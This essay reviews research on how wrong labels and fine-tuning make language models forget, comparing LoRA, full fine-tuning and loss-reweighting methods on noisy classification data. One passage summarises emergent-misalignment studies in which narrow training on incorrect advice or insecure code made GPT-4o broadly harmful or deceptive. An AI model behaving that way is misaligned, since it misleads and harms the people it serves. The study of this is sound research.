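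However, the damage did not grow steadily with the number of facts. Training on ten facts lowered the MMLU score more than training on 500. Ten examples fit in a single batch, so the model trained on ten facts received only about ten updates, all on the same few answers. It then began to repeat itself, answering "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times, and the number of different answers it gave fell by half.

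The model also began to fail on questions it had always answered correctly. Of 2,732 such questions, it got 409 wrong every time after learning ten new facts, and 314 after learning a hundred. Some of these changes are less serious than they look. In one published example, the model's answer for a person's birthplace changed from "Iran" to "Tehran", and the scoring counted this as lost knowledge.

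The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, usually saying that it could not find or verify the information. After training on ten new facts, it no longer declined any. Every training example had an answer, so the model could learn to always give one, even from correct data. An email dataset with a label on every message also has an answer for every example.

### Why true facts are only a partial substitute

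A model gives a low probability to both wrong labels and unfamiliar facts, and it can often learn them only by memorising the examples.

But a new fact is usually consistent with what the model has already learned. One of the unknown facts in the study was that Matthew Barlow is a member of the band Ashes of Ares, and a model can learn this without changing its other answers. A wrong label, such as "not a complaint" for "I want my money back", conflicts with how the model would already classify the sentence and with the correct labels on similar emails. Training then has to lower the high probability the model gives to "complaint", which can change the weights more than learning a new fact does. The study may therefore understate the harm from wrong labels.

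The experiment with facts could also overstate how much a model forgets when fine-tuned on noisy labels. The model has to store a separate answer for each fact, while the complaint labels use only two answers. Most labels in a typical noisy dataset are correct and easy to predict, whereas the model didn't know any of the facts in the basic runs.

The study also does not prove that unfamiliarity caused the damage. Pletenev and colleagues repeated the training with extra examples for each new fact, either rewordings of the question or facts the model already knew. With 500 new facts, adding ten known facts for each one lowered the MMLU score from 64.9% to 55.4%. With 3,000 new facts, adding ten rewordings for each lowered it from 57.9% to 44.1%. The added examples were all true, and the known facts were also familiar, but the additions made training about eleven times as long. With only ten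 new facts, however, adding known facts raised MMLU from 61.5% to 65.3%. A run of the same length on known facts alone would have separated the effect of unfamiliar material from the effect of more training.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) supports the idea that the number of examples and the model's familiarity with the facts both matter. It describes five models fine-tuned on facts at five levels of familiarity. At every level, performance peaked at 240 examples and often declined significantly with more. With 1,920 examples, the results depended strongly on how well the model knew the facts beforehand.

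A small change to Pletenev and colleagues' design would make it a direct test of whether wrong labels increase forgetting. An experimenter could shuffle the answers to the same 500 questions, so that each question gets a false answer taken from another. Because the questions, the set of answers and the length of training would stay the same, any further fall in MMLU would come from the answers being wrong.

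### Training GPT-4o on wrong answers

Researchers have also trained stronger models on mixtures of right and wrong answers, but mostly to measure performance on the trained subject or the model's general behaviour. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on code, finance, health and law. Each run used 6,000 examples, 10% to 90% of them correct, and was repeated with three seeds. The wrong answers were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in code, which had only obvious errors.

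GPT-4o scored between 96% and 100% in these subjects before fine-tuning, so any large drop means it lost an ability it already had. In finance, health and law, performance was poor when only 10% of the training answers were correct, rose sharply at 25%, and then levelled off. Models trained mostly on obvious errors did worse than those trained mostly on subtle ones.

The effect of low noise rates, which matters most in practice, is unclear. The paper's abstract describes the damage at 10% to 25% wrong data as dramatic, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. The experiment also lacks a model fine-tuned on correct answers only. The point marked "100% correct" in the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so a small drop at 90% correct could come from the wrong answers or from fine-tuning itself. Each test had only 100 questions, which language models both wrote and marked.

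*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* contains a similar result for a small model trained with QLoRA. Qwen2 0.5B classified 70.0% of reviews correctly before fine-tuning, but only 57.7% after training on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. Here too, accuracy fell on the task with the wrong labels. Neither study shows whether wrong answers about health would make a model worse at arithmetic, or whether wrong complaint labels would make it worse at sorting by department.

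Studies of emergent misalignment do test models outside the subject they were trained on. Emergent misalignment is harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears on unrelated questions after narrow training, for example on bad advice about cars. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice with GPT-4o trained on correct advice in the same subjects, a matched comparison that Ouyang and colleagues' work lacks. Only the models trained on incorrect advice became broadly misaligned. In mixed datasets, the effect depended on the share of incorrect advice.

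This is good evidence that wrong answers can have effects far outside their subject, but it concerns a model's behaviour rather than its abilities. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that lost ability can show up as misalignment on the usual tests. Their own benchmark tracks capability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

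Misalignment of this sort can also be reversed quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely in a model trained on insecure code. This suggests that training on insecure code had changed which behaviour the model displayed rather than erasing what it had already learned.

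## Labels that contradict what the model is sure of

Direct tests have not clearly shown that wrong labels increase forgetting, but there is a good reason to expect it. Training changes a model most when its prediction is far from the label, and if the model already knows the task, its prediction will be far from a wrong label. In 2026, researchers traced much of the forgetting in some ordinary fine-tuning runs to this kind of mismatch. The answers in those runs were correct, so this is only indirect evidence about wrong labels.

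### How hard a wrong label pulls

A model gives each possible answer k a score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (the sum of e^(z_j) over all answers j)

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p_y, where y is the label. Substituting the formula for p_y gives

loss = −z_y + ln(the sum of e^(z_j))

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each score. The first term contributes −1 for the label's own score and nothing for the others. The second contributes e^(z_k) divided by the sum, which is p_k again. Therefore

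gradient for answer k = p_k − 1 if k is the label, and p_k if it is not

The gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the label's score and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

Suppose the company's model is 98% sure that an email is a complaint. If the label is "complaint", the gradient for that answer is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02. If someone has flipped the label to "other", the gradient is 0.98, which is 49 times as large and in the opposite direction.

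Now take a large group of real complaints so similar that the model gives them all the same probability p of being complaints, and suppose 20% of the labels are flipped. The average gradient is

0.8 × (p − 1) + 0.2 × p = p − 0.8

At p = 0.98, the 20% of labels that are flipped contribute 0.196 to the average pull on the model's confidence, and the 80% that are correct contribute −0.016. The two contributions cancel only when the model's confidence has fallen to 80%.

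The model would still answer "complaint", so its accuracy on these emails would not fall. But if the keyword rule mislabels 60% of the grateful emails that mention a refund, training on that group pushes the model toward the wrong answer until it is 60% sure of it.

Other abilities can get worse because the scores depend on weights that the model also uses elsewhere. The gradient for the weights is the output gradient multiplied by a second factor, which measures how much each weight affects each score. LoRA restricts the second factor by limiting how the weights can change. It does not alter the output gradient, which still starts out 49 times as large for a flipped label.

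### Confident conflicts

In a generative model, every token of a training answer acts as a label. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that a low probability is not enough to identify the harmful ones. They also measure the model's entropy at each position:

H = −(the sum of p_k × ln p_k over all tokens k)

Entropy is close to zero when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the training token has a low probability and the entropy is high, the model has no strong prediction. If both are low, the model gives nearly all the probability to a different token. Diao and colleagues call this a confident conflict. In their example, the model predicts "ball" where the training answer has "truncated icosahedron".

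In a pilot experiment, they ignored every training token that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. Forgetting almost disappeared, and they concluded that confident conflicts are its main cause. They don't report a control run that ignored the same number of improbable tokens on which the model was uncertain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conflict from that of difficulty.

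Their full method keeps all the tokens but multiplies the loss on each by

weight = H / ln 20

H covers only the 20 most probable tokens, so it is at most ln 20 and the weight lies between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.23 when the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 0.03 when the split is 98% to 2%.

Diao and colleagues trained three models for up to ten epochs on 19,000 math problems with worked answers. The general score is the average of the scores on MMLU, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and CLUEWSC (a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to).

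| Model | General: before (%) | General: ordinary training (%) | General: entropy-weighted (%) | Maths: before (%) | Maths: ordinary training (%) | Maths: entropy-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 |

The weighting prevented 3.6 of the 4.6 points of forgetting in Qwen3-4B, but only 2.1 of the 6.0 points in GLM4-9B. Either most of GLM4-9B's loss came from something other than confident conflicts, or the weighting left much of their effect in place. Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's loss was on the Chinese pronoun test, where its score fell from 85.2% to 74.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

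Qwen3-4B also learned very little mathematics, so it is a poor test of whether the weighting reduces learning. Qwen2.5-32B is a better test because it gained 22.7 points with ordinary training. With the weighting, it gained 21.7 points, only 1 point less, and forgot two thirds less.

The same weighting made little difference in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on a different set of mathematics problems. Plain LoRA raised the average general score of all three models, so there was little forgetting to prevent. Adding the entropy weights changed both the general and the mathematics averages by about a point or less.

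### Why conflict might do more damage than uncertainty

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, which they describe as very large when a label contradicts a confident model and smaller when the model is uncertain. Under the gradient formula, the difference is much smaller if the model assigns the label the same probability in both cases.

Suppose the label has a probability of 2%. In a confident conflict, one rival token has the other 98%, and the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is √(0.98² + 0.98²) = 1.39. If the 98% is instead spread thinly over thousands of tokens, each adds almost nothing and the length is about 0.98. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) identifies these as the lowest-entropy and highest-entropy arrangements for a given label probability. They also give the longest and shortest gradients, so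 the gradient from a confident conflict is at most √2 (about 1.4) times as long as the gradient from an uncertain token with the same label probability.

Raising the label's probability from 2% to 90% also requires the same increase in its score, 6.1, in both cases.

The extra damage must therefore depend on how far the weights have to move to change the scores, and on what else those weights affect. If a model has learned to recognise complaints from thousands of examples, the weights behind a confident prediction on one email probably help it classify many others. Lowering the "complaint" score for that email may then lower it for the others too. When a prediction is uncertain, training doesn't have to weaken such a well-supported answer.

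An experiment in *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. Three GPT models of up to 6 billion parameters learned 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. The later facts were either all about invented people and things, such as the mother tongue of a fictitious "Sylvan Myrthil", or all contradictions of what the model had learned. The models kept most of the earlier, unrelated facts after learning about invented subjects, but lost many of them after learning the contradictions.

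With full fine-tuning, the models needed twice as many epochs to learn the contradictions, which fits the idea that the weights had to change more. Longer training could itself have caused some of the forgetting, but the LoRA runs used the same settings in both conditions, and those models still forgot the old facts even though they learned fewer of the contradictory ones. LoRA therefore did not protect against the kind of label that did the most harm.

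This comparison is closer to label noise than the experiments with unfamiliar but true facts are. The statements about invented subjects were also false, so falsehood alone cannot explain the difference. But the facts the models lost had the same simple form as the contradictions. A model trained to answer 1,000 familiar questions wrongly may have learned to answer such questions wrongly in general. The experiment does not show whether it would also get worse at arithmetic.

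Surprising training text can also do harm, and its probability can predict how much without a measure of entropy. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text per run, each ending in one of twelve keywords. After training on a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, a model began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The less probable a keyword was in its text before training, the more the model used it in other contexts afterwards. This spread was rare when the initial probability was above about one in a thousand.

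Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including entropy, and found that the keyword's probability was the best single predictor. This counts against relying on entropy, although they did not test the two together. The spreading was much weaker outside the keyword's own theme, so a text about colours had little effect on answers about countries. Discarding the largest weight changes was one of two remedies that reduced the spreading by 50% to 95%, which again suggests that how far the weights move matters.

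### Conflict without wrong labels

Diao and colleagues kept only training answers whose results they had verified. Their experiment therefore shows harm from conflict with the model's confident predictions, not from wrong answers. The conflicts they show are mostly names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and stray text. A worked answer is still correct if it calls a character Jayden where the model expected another name.

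If the explanation is right, a moderate number of wrong labels might add little to the forgetting in a dataset of long answers, because names and wording can already cause many confident conflicts in clean data. The explanation also implies that mislabelled examples should do more harm to other abilities when the model is good at the target task than when it can't do the task at all, because a wrong label is a confident conflict only if the model is already sure of the right answer. A model that starts out unable to do the task may develop these conflicts during training, if it learns the correct labels first and is then trained on the wrong ones again in later epochs.

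Nobody has tested these predictions by flipping labels and counting the resulting conflicts.

### Favouring easy examples

A simpler remedy gives less weight to whole examples that the pretrained model finds hard. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, call their version FLOW. Before training, it measures the pretrained model's loss on each example and fixes the example's weight at

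weight = e^(−loss / median loss)

An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, one with twice that loss gets 0.14, and one with almost no loss gets nearly 1. Sanyal and colleagues tested this weighting on 395,000 mathematics problems. MBPP is a programming benchmark.

| Model and method | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before training | 24.5 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
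| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.4 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 60.4 | 44.3 | 25.8 |
| FLOW | 62.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| FLOW with LoRA | 61.5 | 47.7 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 26.0 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.0 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 63.8 | 51.0 | 34.0 |
| FLOW | 65.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

Both models learned more and forgot less with FLOW than with LoRA. Sanyal and colleagues also got better results from LoRA when they combined it with FLOW, so restricting the weights and choosing the examples are separate protections.

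On noisy labels, FLOW would work as a filter. If the model classifies an email with 98% confidence, a flipped label has a loss of 3.9, against 0.02 for a correct one. If most of the emails are that easy, the median loss is also about 0.02, and the flipped label's weight is practically zero. But a correct label to which the model gives only 60% confidence has a loss of 0.5, so its weight would also be practically zero. Training would then use only the emails the model has least to learn from. With one-word labels, the company would need a setting that reduces weights less sharply than the median does.

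### Taking smaller steps when the loss is high

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, leave every token at full weight and adjust the learning rate instead. They proved that, for a network with bounded inputs and weights, the rise in loss on old material in a single training step is at most

C₁ × learning rate × √loss + C₂ × (learning rate)² × loss

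where "loss" is the current loss on the new data and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term dominates when steps are small. Their method, FINCH, keeps that term roughly constant by setting

learning rate = base rate / √(recent average loss)

up to a fixed maximum. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. The bound only limits how bad forgetting can get and may be far above the actual amount, so the case for the method depends on its results.

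One test trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The last column is the average change on four general benchmarks. DFT weights each training token by the probability the model gives it.

| Method | Questions about the authors (%) | General change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
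| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 |
| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

FINCH was the only method that learned the new facts with little forgetting. Over six combinations of model and task, the models' general scores fell by a total of 3.9 points with FINCH and 61.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA forgot almost as much as ordinary fine-tuning in this test. FLOW did far worse than in its original experiments, probably because invented biographies contain few easy examples.

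The comparison may somewhat overstate FINCH's advantage. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings of most other methods by accuracy on the new task alone, which can select a needlessly high learning rate. An ordinary run at a rate between the two in the table might have kept most of the learning while forgetting less.

They ruled out one simpler alternative, capping the size of the gradient. A tight cap reduced accuracy on the new facts to 71.8% and still lowered general benchmark scores by 7.1 points. Adam may explain this, since it rescales gradients, which largely undoes a uniform reduction.

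None of these experiments included deliberately wrong labels, which FINCH may handle poorly. Its learning rate depends on the average loss, so a mislabelled email slows learning from the correctly labelled ones in the same batch and still influences the update more than they do. The rate also rises as the loss falls. On noisy data, the loss gets close to zero only once the model has memorised the wrong labels, so FINCH could take its largest steps while the model is memorising them.

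### Correct labels that look like errors

Suppose the company counts every message about a late parcel as a complaint, even a polite one. The model assigns a 98% probability to "not a complaint" for the message "My parcel was due on Monday, could you check where it is?" The label "complaint" is correct by the company's definition, and the company is training the model to change answers like this one. But the label's probability and the prediction's entropy are as low as they are for the keyword rule's mistake on "Thank you for the quick refund", so a method that suppresses the mistaken label also suppresses the correct one.

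Diao and colleagues accept this objection. They advise against using their method to correct outdated facts, and they warn that it would protect a model's confident errors. They also tried ignoring the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Qwen3-4B then scored 65.6% in mathematics, down from 68.3% before training. They take this as a sign that labels contradicting the model's confident predictions carry information it needs. However, this version also ignored tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, which weakens the evidence.

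DFT gives clearer evidence. In Prashant and colleagues' test, the model trained with DFT forgot little about the world, but its accuracy on the new facts rose by only 2.3 points, compared with 30 points for ordinary training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, found the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on solutions with a separate reasoning section, a format the model rarely produced by itself. On a set of competition problems, the model scored 43.7% before training, 52.4% after two epochs of ordinary training and 38.1% with DFT, because it never learned the format under DFT.

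Their own method, InfoSFT, gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability. With q for the probability of the training token, the weight is

q × [ln(0.93/0.07) − ln(q/(1 − q))], or zero if that is negative

This weight peaks near q = 0.57 and reaches zero at 0.93, so the method gives no weight to tokens the model already predicts well and little to very improbable ones. InfoSFT alone scored 47.5% on the competition problems, better than DFT but still below ordinary training. Sabbaghi and colleagues recommend one epoch of ordinary training to make the new format familiar, followed by InfoSFT. This combination reached 50.9%. In comparisons across many learning rates on chemistry questions and software tool use, InfoSFT generally kept more of the model's earlier abilities for the same amount of learning.

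These methods would treat flipped labels quite differently. The table below again uses a group of similar complaints with 20% of the labels flipped. The first column gives the confidence in "complaint" at which the average pull stops. The second gives the pull towards the right answer when the model starts out 98% sure of the wrong one, as a multiple of the pull on an undecided model.

| Loss | Pull stops at | Pull on a confidently wrong model |
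|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 2.6 |
| Entropy-weighted | 80% | 0.37 |
| InfoSFT | 83% | 0.26 |
| DFT | 100% | 0.08 |

The entropy weight depends only on the model's prediction, so it shrinks the pull of correct and flipped labels by the same factor. This slows the loss of confidence but does not change the level at which confidence settles. DFT multiplies the flipped label's pull of 0.98 by 0.02 and the correct label's pull of 0.02 by 0.98, which makes them equal, so the majority label determines which answer the model learns. DFT therefore resists scattered errors best but is the slowest to correct a confident mistake. If most labels in the group are wrong, as with the refund emails, all four losses lead the model to the wrong answer.

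Li, He and colleagues propose adjusting the model after training instead. Token weights can reduce or enlarge a label's effect but cannot reverse what the model has already learned from it. Their method freezes a finished LoRA adapter and then learns how strongly to apply each part of it to each token, from a negative amount to several times its full strength, by making the model's predictions more certain. In their analysis of a case with two possible answers, greater certainty favours the helpful parts of the adapter only if the right answer is already the more likely one, and otherwise favours the harmful parts. The method had the best mathematics scores in their tests, but they chose the best of 42 settings on the same benchmarks they report.

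When a model confidently predicts something other than the label, its confidence cannot settle which of the two is wrong. That takes outside evidence, such as a second opinion on the label, but these conflicts can show which labels to check. Before training, the company could have someone read the emails to whose labels the model gives the lowest probability, correct the keyword rule's mistakes, and keep the correct labels, which the model needs to learn.

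## Adapters and full fine-tuning on deliberately flipped labels

Checking labels by hand takes time, and the company might hope to skip this by using LoRA, if an adapter is too small to memorise wrong labels. Two studies compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on labels that the researchers had deliberately flipped. Both measured accuracy on the noisy task itself, using correctly labelled test examples. Neither tested the model's earlier abilities, so their results are about fitting wrong labels, not forgetting.

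LoRA finished up to 21 points ahead of full fine-tuning in the 2024 study, but 1.6 points behind in the April 2026 study. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in when the researchers measured accuracy and which labels they flipped.

### BERT after twenty epochs

In *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) fine-tuned BERT on two main datasets. SST-5 grades sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and BANKING77 sorts short customer queries to a bank into 77 kinds of request. Their LoRA adapters had rank 4 and changed only the query and value matrices. They trained every model for 20 epochs and searched for learning rates separately for each method, trying rates ten times as high for LoRA.

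They reported each run's peak accuracy, which is the best test accuracy at any point in training, and its late accuracy, which is the average test accuracy over the last few epochs.

| Dataset and noise | Full: peak (%) | Full: late (%) | LoRA: peak (%) | LoRA: late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 60% symmetric | 47.9 | 35.5 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| BANKING77, 60% symmetric | 78.2 | 58.5 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
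| SST-5, 40% asymmetric | 46.1 | 37.4 | 47.2 | 41.8 |
| BANKING77, 40% asymmetric | 66.9 | 54.6 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| SST-5, 60% instance-dependent | 44.8 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 39.8 |

With correct labels, the two methods were practically equal, at about 53% on SST-5 and 93% on BANKING77.

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning is almost entirely in late accuracy. Across the twelve settings with symmetric or asymmetric noise, LoRA's late accuracy was higher in all twelve, by an average of 6.2 points. Its peak accuracy was higher in only six, and the average difference was 0.3 points. At the lower rates of asymmetric noise (10% and 20%), LoRA's peak accuracy was slightly lower on both datasets.

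The last row of the table matters most for a company with weak labels. To make instance-dependent noise, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the correct labels, then flipped labels to the class it rated second most likely, most often where its top two classes were close. At a noise rate of 60%, LoRA's late advantage on SST-5 was only 0.9 points, compared with 10.6 under symmetric noise. At 40% it was still 3 points. So LoRA's protection seems to be weakest when many labels are wrong and the errors depend on the content of the text.

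BitFit, another small method, was more resistant than LoRA. It trains only the constants that a model adds inside each layer, which make up about 0.08% of BERT's parameters, against 0.11% for this LoRA. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for, BitFit's late accuracy at 60% symmetric noise was 91.9%, compared with 77.2% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues attribute the resistance of all the small methods to their limited capacity, and Steele (2026) offers a theoretical argument for this explanation in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*.

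### What separates the peak from the late figure

Earlier work on BERT explains why the two figures can be so far apart. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) shuffled up to half of the labels in the training data, then fully fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text. BERT first learned the general patterns, and accuracy rose quickly. Accuracy then stayed level for several epochs, during which the model still predicted the correct labels for mislabelled training examples. Finally, it began to memorise the wrong labels, and accuracy on new text fell.

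Peak accuracy comes from the first two phases and late accuracy from the third. In the middle phase, even without an adapter, performance with 30% of the labels wrong was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

Late accuracy therefore depends on how long the models were trained. If Kim and colleagues had stopped after five epochs, full fine-tuning would probably have looked better, and if they had continued to a hundred epochs, LoRA might have looked worse. Late accuracy also depends on the learning rate, because a lower rate would have delayed memorisation. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they chose the rates by peak or late accuracy.

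The peak figure has a different weakness. It is the best of many test results, chosen using correct test labels, so it is slightly too high, and a company with only noisy labels could not be sure of reaching it.

Low late accuracy is also an indirect sign of memorising, because a model can memorise wrong answers without getting worse at new questions. The language models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) learned addition from examples that included false sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. At first they gave the correct totals even for the falsely labelled examples (5485 in this case). Later they memorised the false totals, yet their accuracy on new sums stayed nearly perfect. This outcome may be unusual, because addition follows an exact rule and film reviews do not. But it means that two methods with the same late accuracy may have memorised very different numbers of wrong labels. To compare how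 much they memorised, an experimenter has to check the mislabelled training examples directly.

### Do adapters also learn less from correct labels?

Kim and colleagues did look at the training examples, and found that at 60% noise the adapters had a high loss on the mislabelled ones, as desired, but also a much higher loss on the correctly labelled ones than in training without noise. The researchers concluded that wrong labels interfere with a small adapter's learning of the right ones.

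Part of this gap is unavoidable in a model that doesn't memorise. In a group of similar SST-5 sentences whose true grade is "positive", 60% symmetric noise leaves 40% with that label and moves 15% to each of the other four. A model that cannot tell which sentences are mislabelled minimises its average loss by giving "positive" a probability of 40%. Its loss on a correctly labelled sentence is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, even though its top prediction is always right. Full fine-tuning gets a lower loss on these sentences partly by memorising each label, right or wrong.

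The peak accuracies are better evidence that LoRA can learn a task less well than full fine-tuning. On BANKING77 with 40% asymmetric noise, LoRA peaked 2.4 points lower, but on SST-5 with the same noise it peaked 1.1 points higher.

### Clean routing

To get more from the correct labels, Kim and colleagues proposed clean routing, or CleaR, which exposes the adapter mainly to examples that are probably labelled correctly. It works with LoRA and with other small methods, as follows:

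1. Train the adapter normally for a few epochs (they tried between three and ten).
2. Take each example's loss from the previous epoch. Fit two overlapping bell curves to these losses, one for low values and one for high values, and let p be the probability that the example belongs to the low curve. Correct labels should mostly have low losses, because models learn them first.
3. At every layer, decide at random whether this example passes through the adapter. The probability that it does is γp, where γ is a fixed number between 0.5 and 1. Otherwise the example passes through the frozen layer alone.
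4. Update the parts of the adapter that the example passed through, along with the output layer. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to the average of its earlier ones, because the random choices would otherwise make training unstable.
5. Recalculate p after each epoch.

With γ = 0.8, an email with p = 0.95 would pass through the adapter in about nine of BERT's twelve layers, and an email with p = 0.1 in about one, so a doubtful example still has a small influence. At test time, the method treats every example as clean.

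At 60% symmetric noise, clean routing raised LoRA's late accuracy from 46.1% to 48.9% on SST-5 and from 77.5% to 83.5% on BANKING77. Peak accuracies rose by about 2 points. With instance-dependent noise, clean routing raised LoRA's late accuracy from 39.8% to 44.8%.

Most of the benefit came from choosing the right examples. The researchers tested this on SST-5 with another kind of adapter, which inserts small extra layers, and left out the stabilising term:

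| Which examples pass through the adapter | Peak (%) | Late (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 47.2 | 40.0 |
| A random selection | 47.5 | 40.5 |
| Mostly those with low losses | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| Only those classed as clean, by a fixed cut-off | 48.1 | 44.2 |
| Mostly those with high losses | 46.9 | 34.3 |

The random selection did no better than using everything, so skipping layers does not help in itself. The fixed cut-off did worse than the gradual version, probably because a mislabelled example that passed the cut-off had its full effect at every layer.

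### A second test on Llama 3.1

CleaR helped a larger model much less. Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with rank-32 LoRA on SST-2, the two-class version of the film-review task, and averaged the results over five seeds. Plain LoRA scored 97.0% with correct labels, 86.4% with 20% symmetric noise and 64.6% with 40%. CleaR scored 87.2% with 20% noise and 66.8% with 40%.

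Plain LoRA offered little protection against the flipped labels. At a noise rate of 40%, a model that gave each new review the label of the most similar training review would score about 60%, and LoRA did only slightly better. The adapter had about 13.6 million trainable parameters for 5,099 training reviews, so it was almost certainly large enough to memorise them.

A separate test in the same study suggests why CleaR added so little. Yuan and colleagues again fitted bell curves to the losses and picked the labels with low losses as correct. On SST-2 with 40% noise, 59.75% of the labels they picked were correct, which is no better than picking at random, since 60% of all the labels were correct. Yet Tänzer and colleagues had found that a simple detector based on BERT's losses reliably identified wrong labels. Timing may explain the difference. Losses separate right from wrong labels only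 until the model has memorised both, and a large model may do so before clean routing begins.

Yuan and colleagues did not fully fine-tune Llama 3.1, so their results can't show whether LoRA did better than full fine-tuning would have. Their closest comparison was on TREC with 20% asymmetric noise, where a fully fine-tuned BERT scored 93.6% and three larger models scored between 93.9% and 94.5%.

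### GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 2 with flipped labels

In the April 2026 study, training on flipped labels made Qwen2 0.5B worse at classifying reviews. The study also covered GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and two other tasks, question answering and translation. In question answering, a "flipped label" was a wrong answer, such as "the 10th century" for the date of the Eiffel Tower. In translation, it was a French sentence unrelated to the English one. The study compared flipped labels with spelling and grammar mistakes added to the text. Flipped labels did the most damage in every task, while spelling mistakes often improved accuracy slightly.

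They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 but used QLoRA for the two larger models, so a difference between GPT-2 and Llama 2 could come from the model or the method. To check, they also trained GPT-2 with LoRA on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. It scored 73.92%, compared with 75.51% with full fine-tuning, and they concluded that the method made almost no difference.

This control is weaker than it looks because, with a test set of about 1,000 reviews, a gap of 1.6 points in either direction is well within chance. The comparison does count against a large advantage for LoRA like the one BERT showed after 20 epochs, at least in this setting, but it does not establish that the two methods are equal.

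Repeated runs of Llama 2 show how little a single run can prove. The researchers trained it with three additional random seeds, using the same reviews and flipping 40% of the labels each time:

| Seed | Clean labels (%) | 40% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| 22 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 27.2 |

One model was unharmed, another lost 11 points and the third collapsed. The researchers suggest that 40% noise is close to a threshold for Llama 2, where the starting values and the order of the examples determine a run's outcome. With differences this large, a single Llama 2 run at each noise rate could easily make 40% noise look less harmful than 20%, so any apparent dip or recovery between noise rates in such runs may be due to the seed.

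The score of 27.2% is also too low for guessing, which would get about half of the reviews right. The model must either have learned to give the opposite answer or have often written something that was neither label, both of which count as errors. A model that has only reversed its answers would be much easier to repair than one that can no longer tell good reviews from bad.

### Which layers the wrong labels changed

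The researchers also compared the internal representations of models trained on noisy labels with those of models trained on clean ones. They used linear CKA, which measures how closely two models match in which pairs of examples they represent as similar. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full match.

The early layers of the noisy and clean models remained very similar. The later layers, which hold most of the information about the task, differed much more, and flipped labels changed them more than spelling or grammar mistakes did. The models' attention patterns hardly changed. Chance differences between runs don't explain the effect. Models trained on clean labels with different seeds had similarities of at least 0.89 to one another, while the corresponding noisy models had similarities of 0.11 to 0.42 to the clean ones.

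Freezing only the early layers would therefore probably do little against wrong labels, since noisy and clean training leave those layers much alike anyway.

Training on wrong labels also changed the model's representations of examples whose predicted label stayed the same. For Qwen2 with 40% noise, similarity in the last layer was 0.61 for these reviews, compared with 0.26 for reviews whose predicted label changed. Accuracy on the noisy task can therefore understate how much training has altered a model, though a change in representation isn't necessarily a loss of ability.

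### Why the results differ

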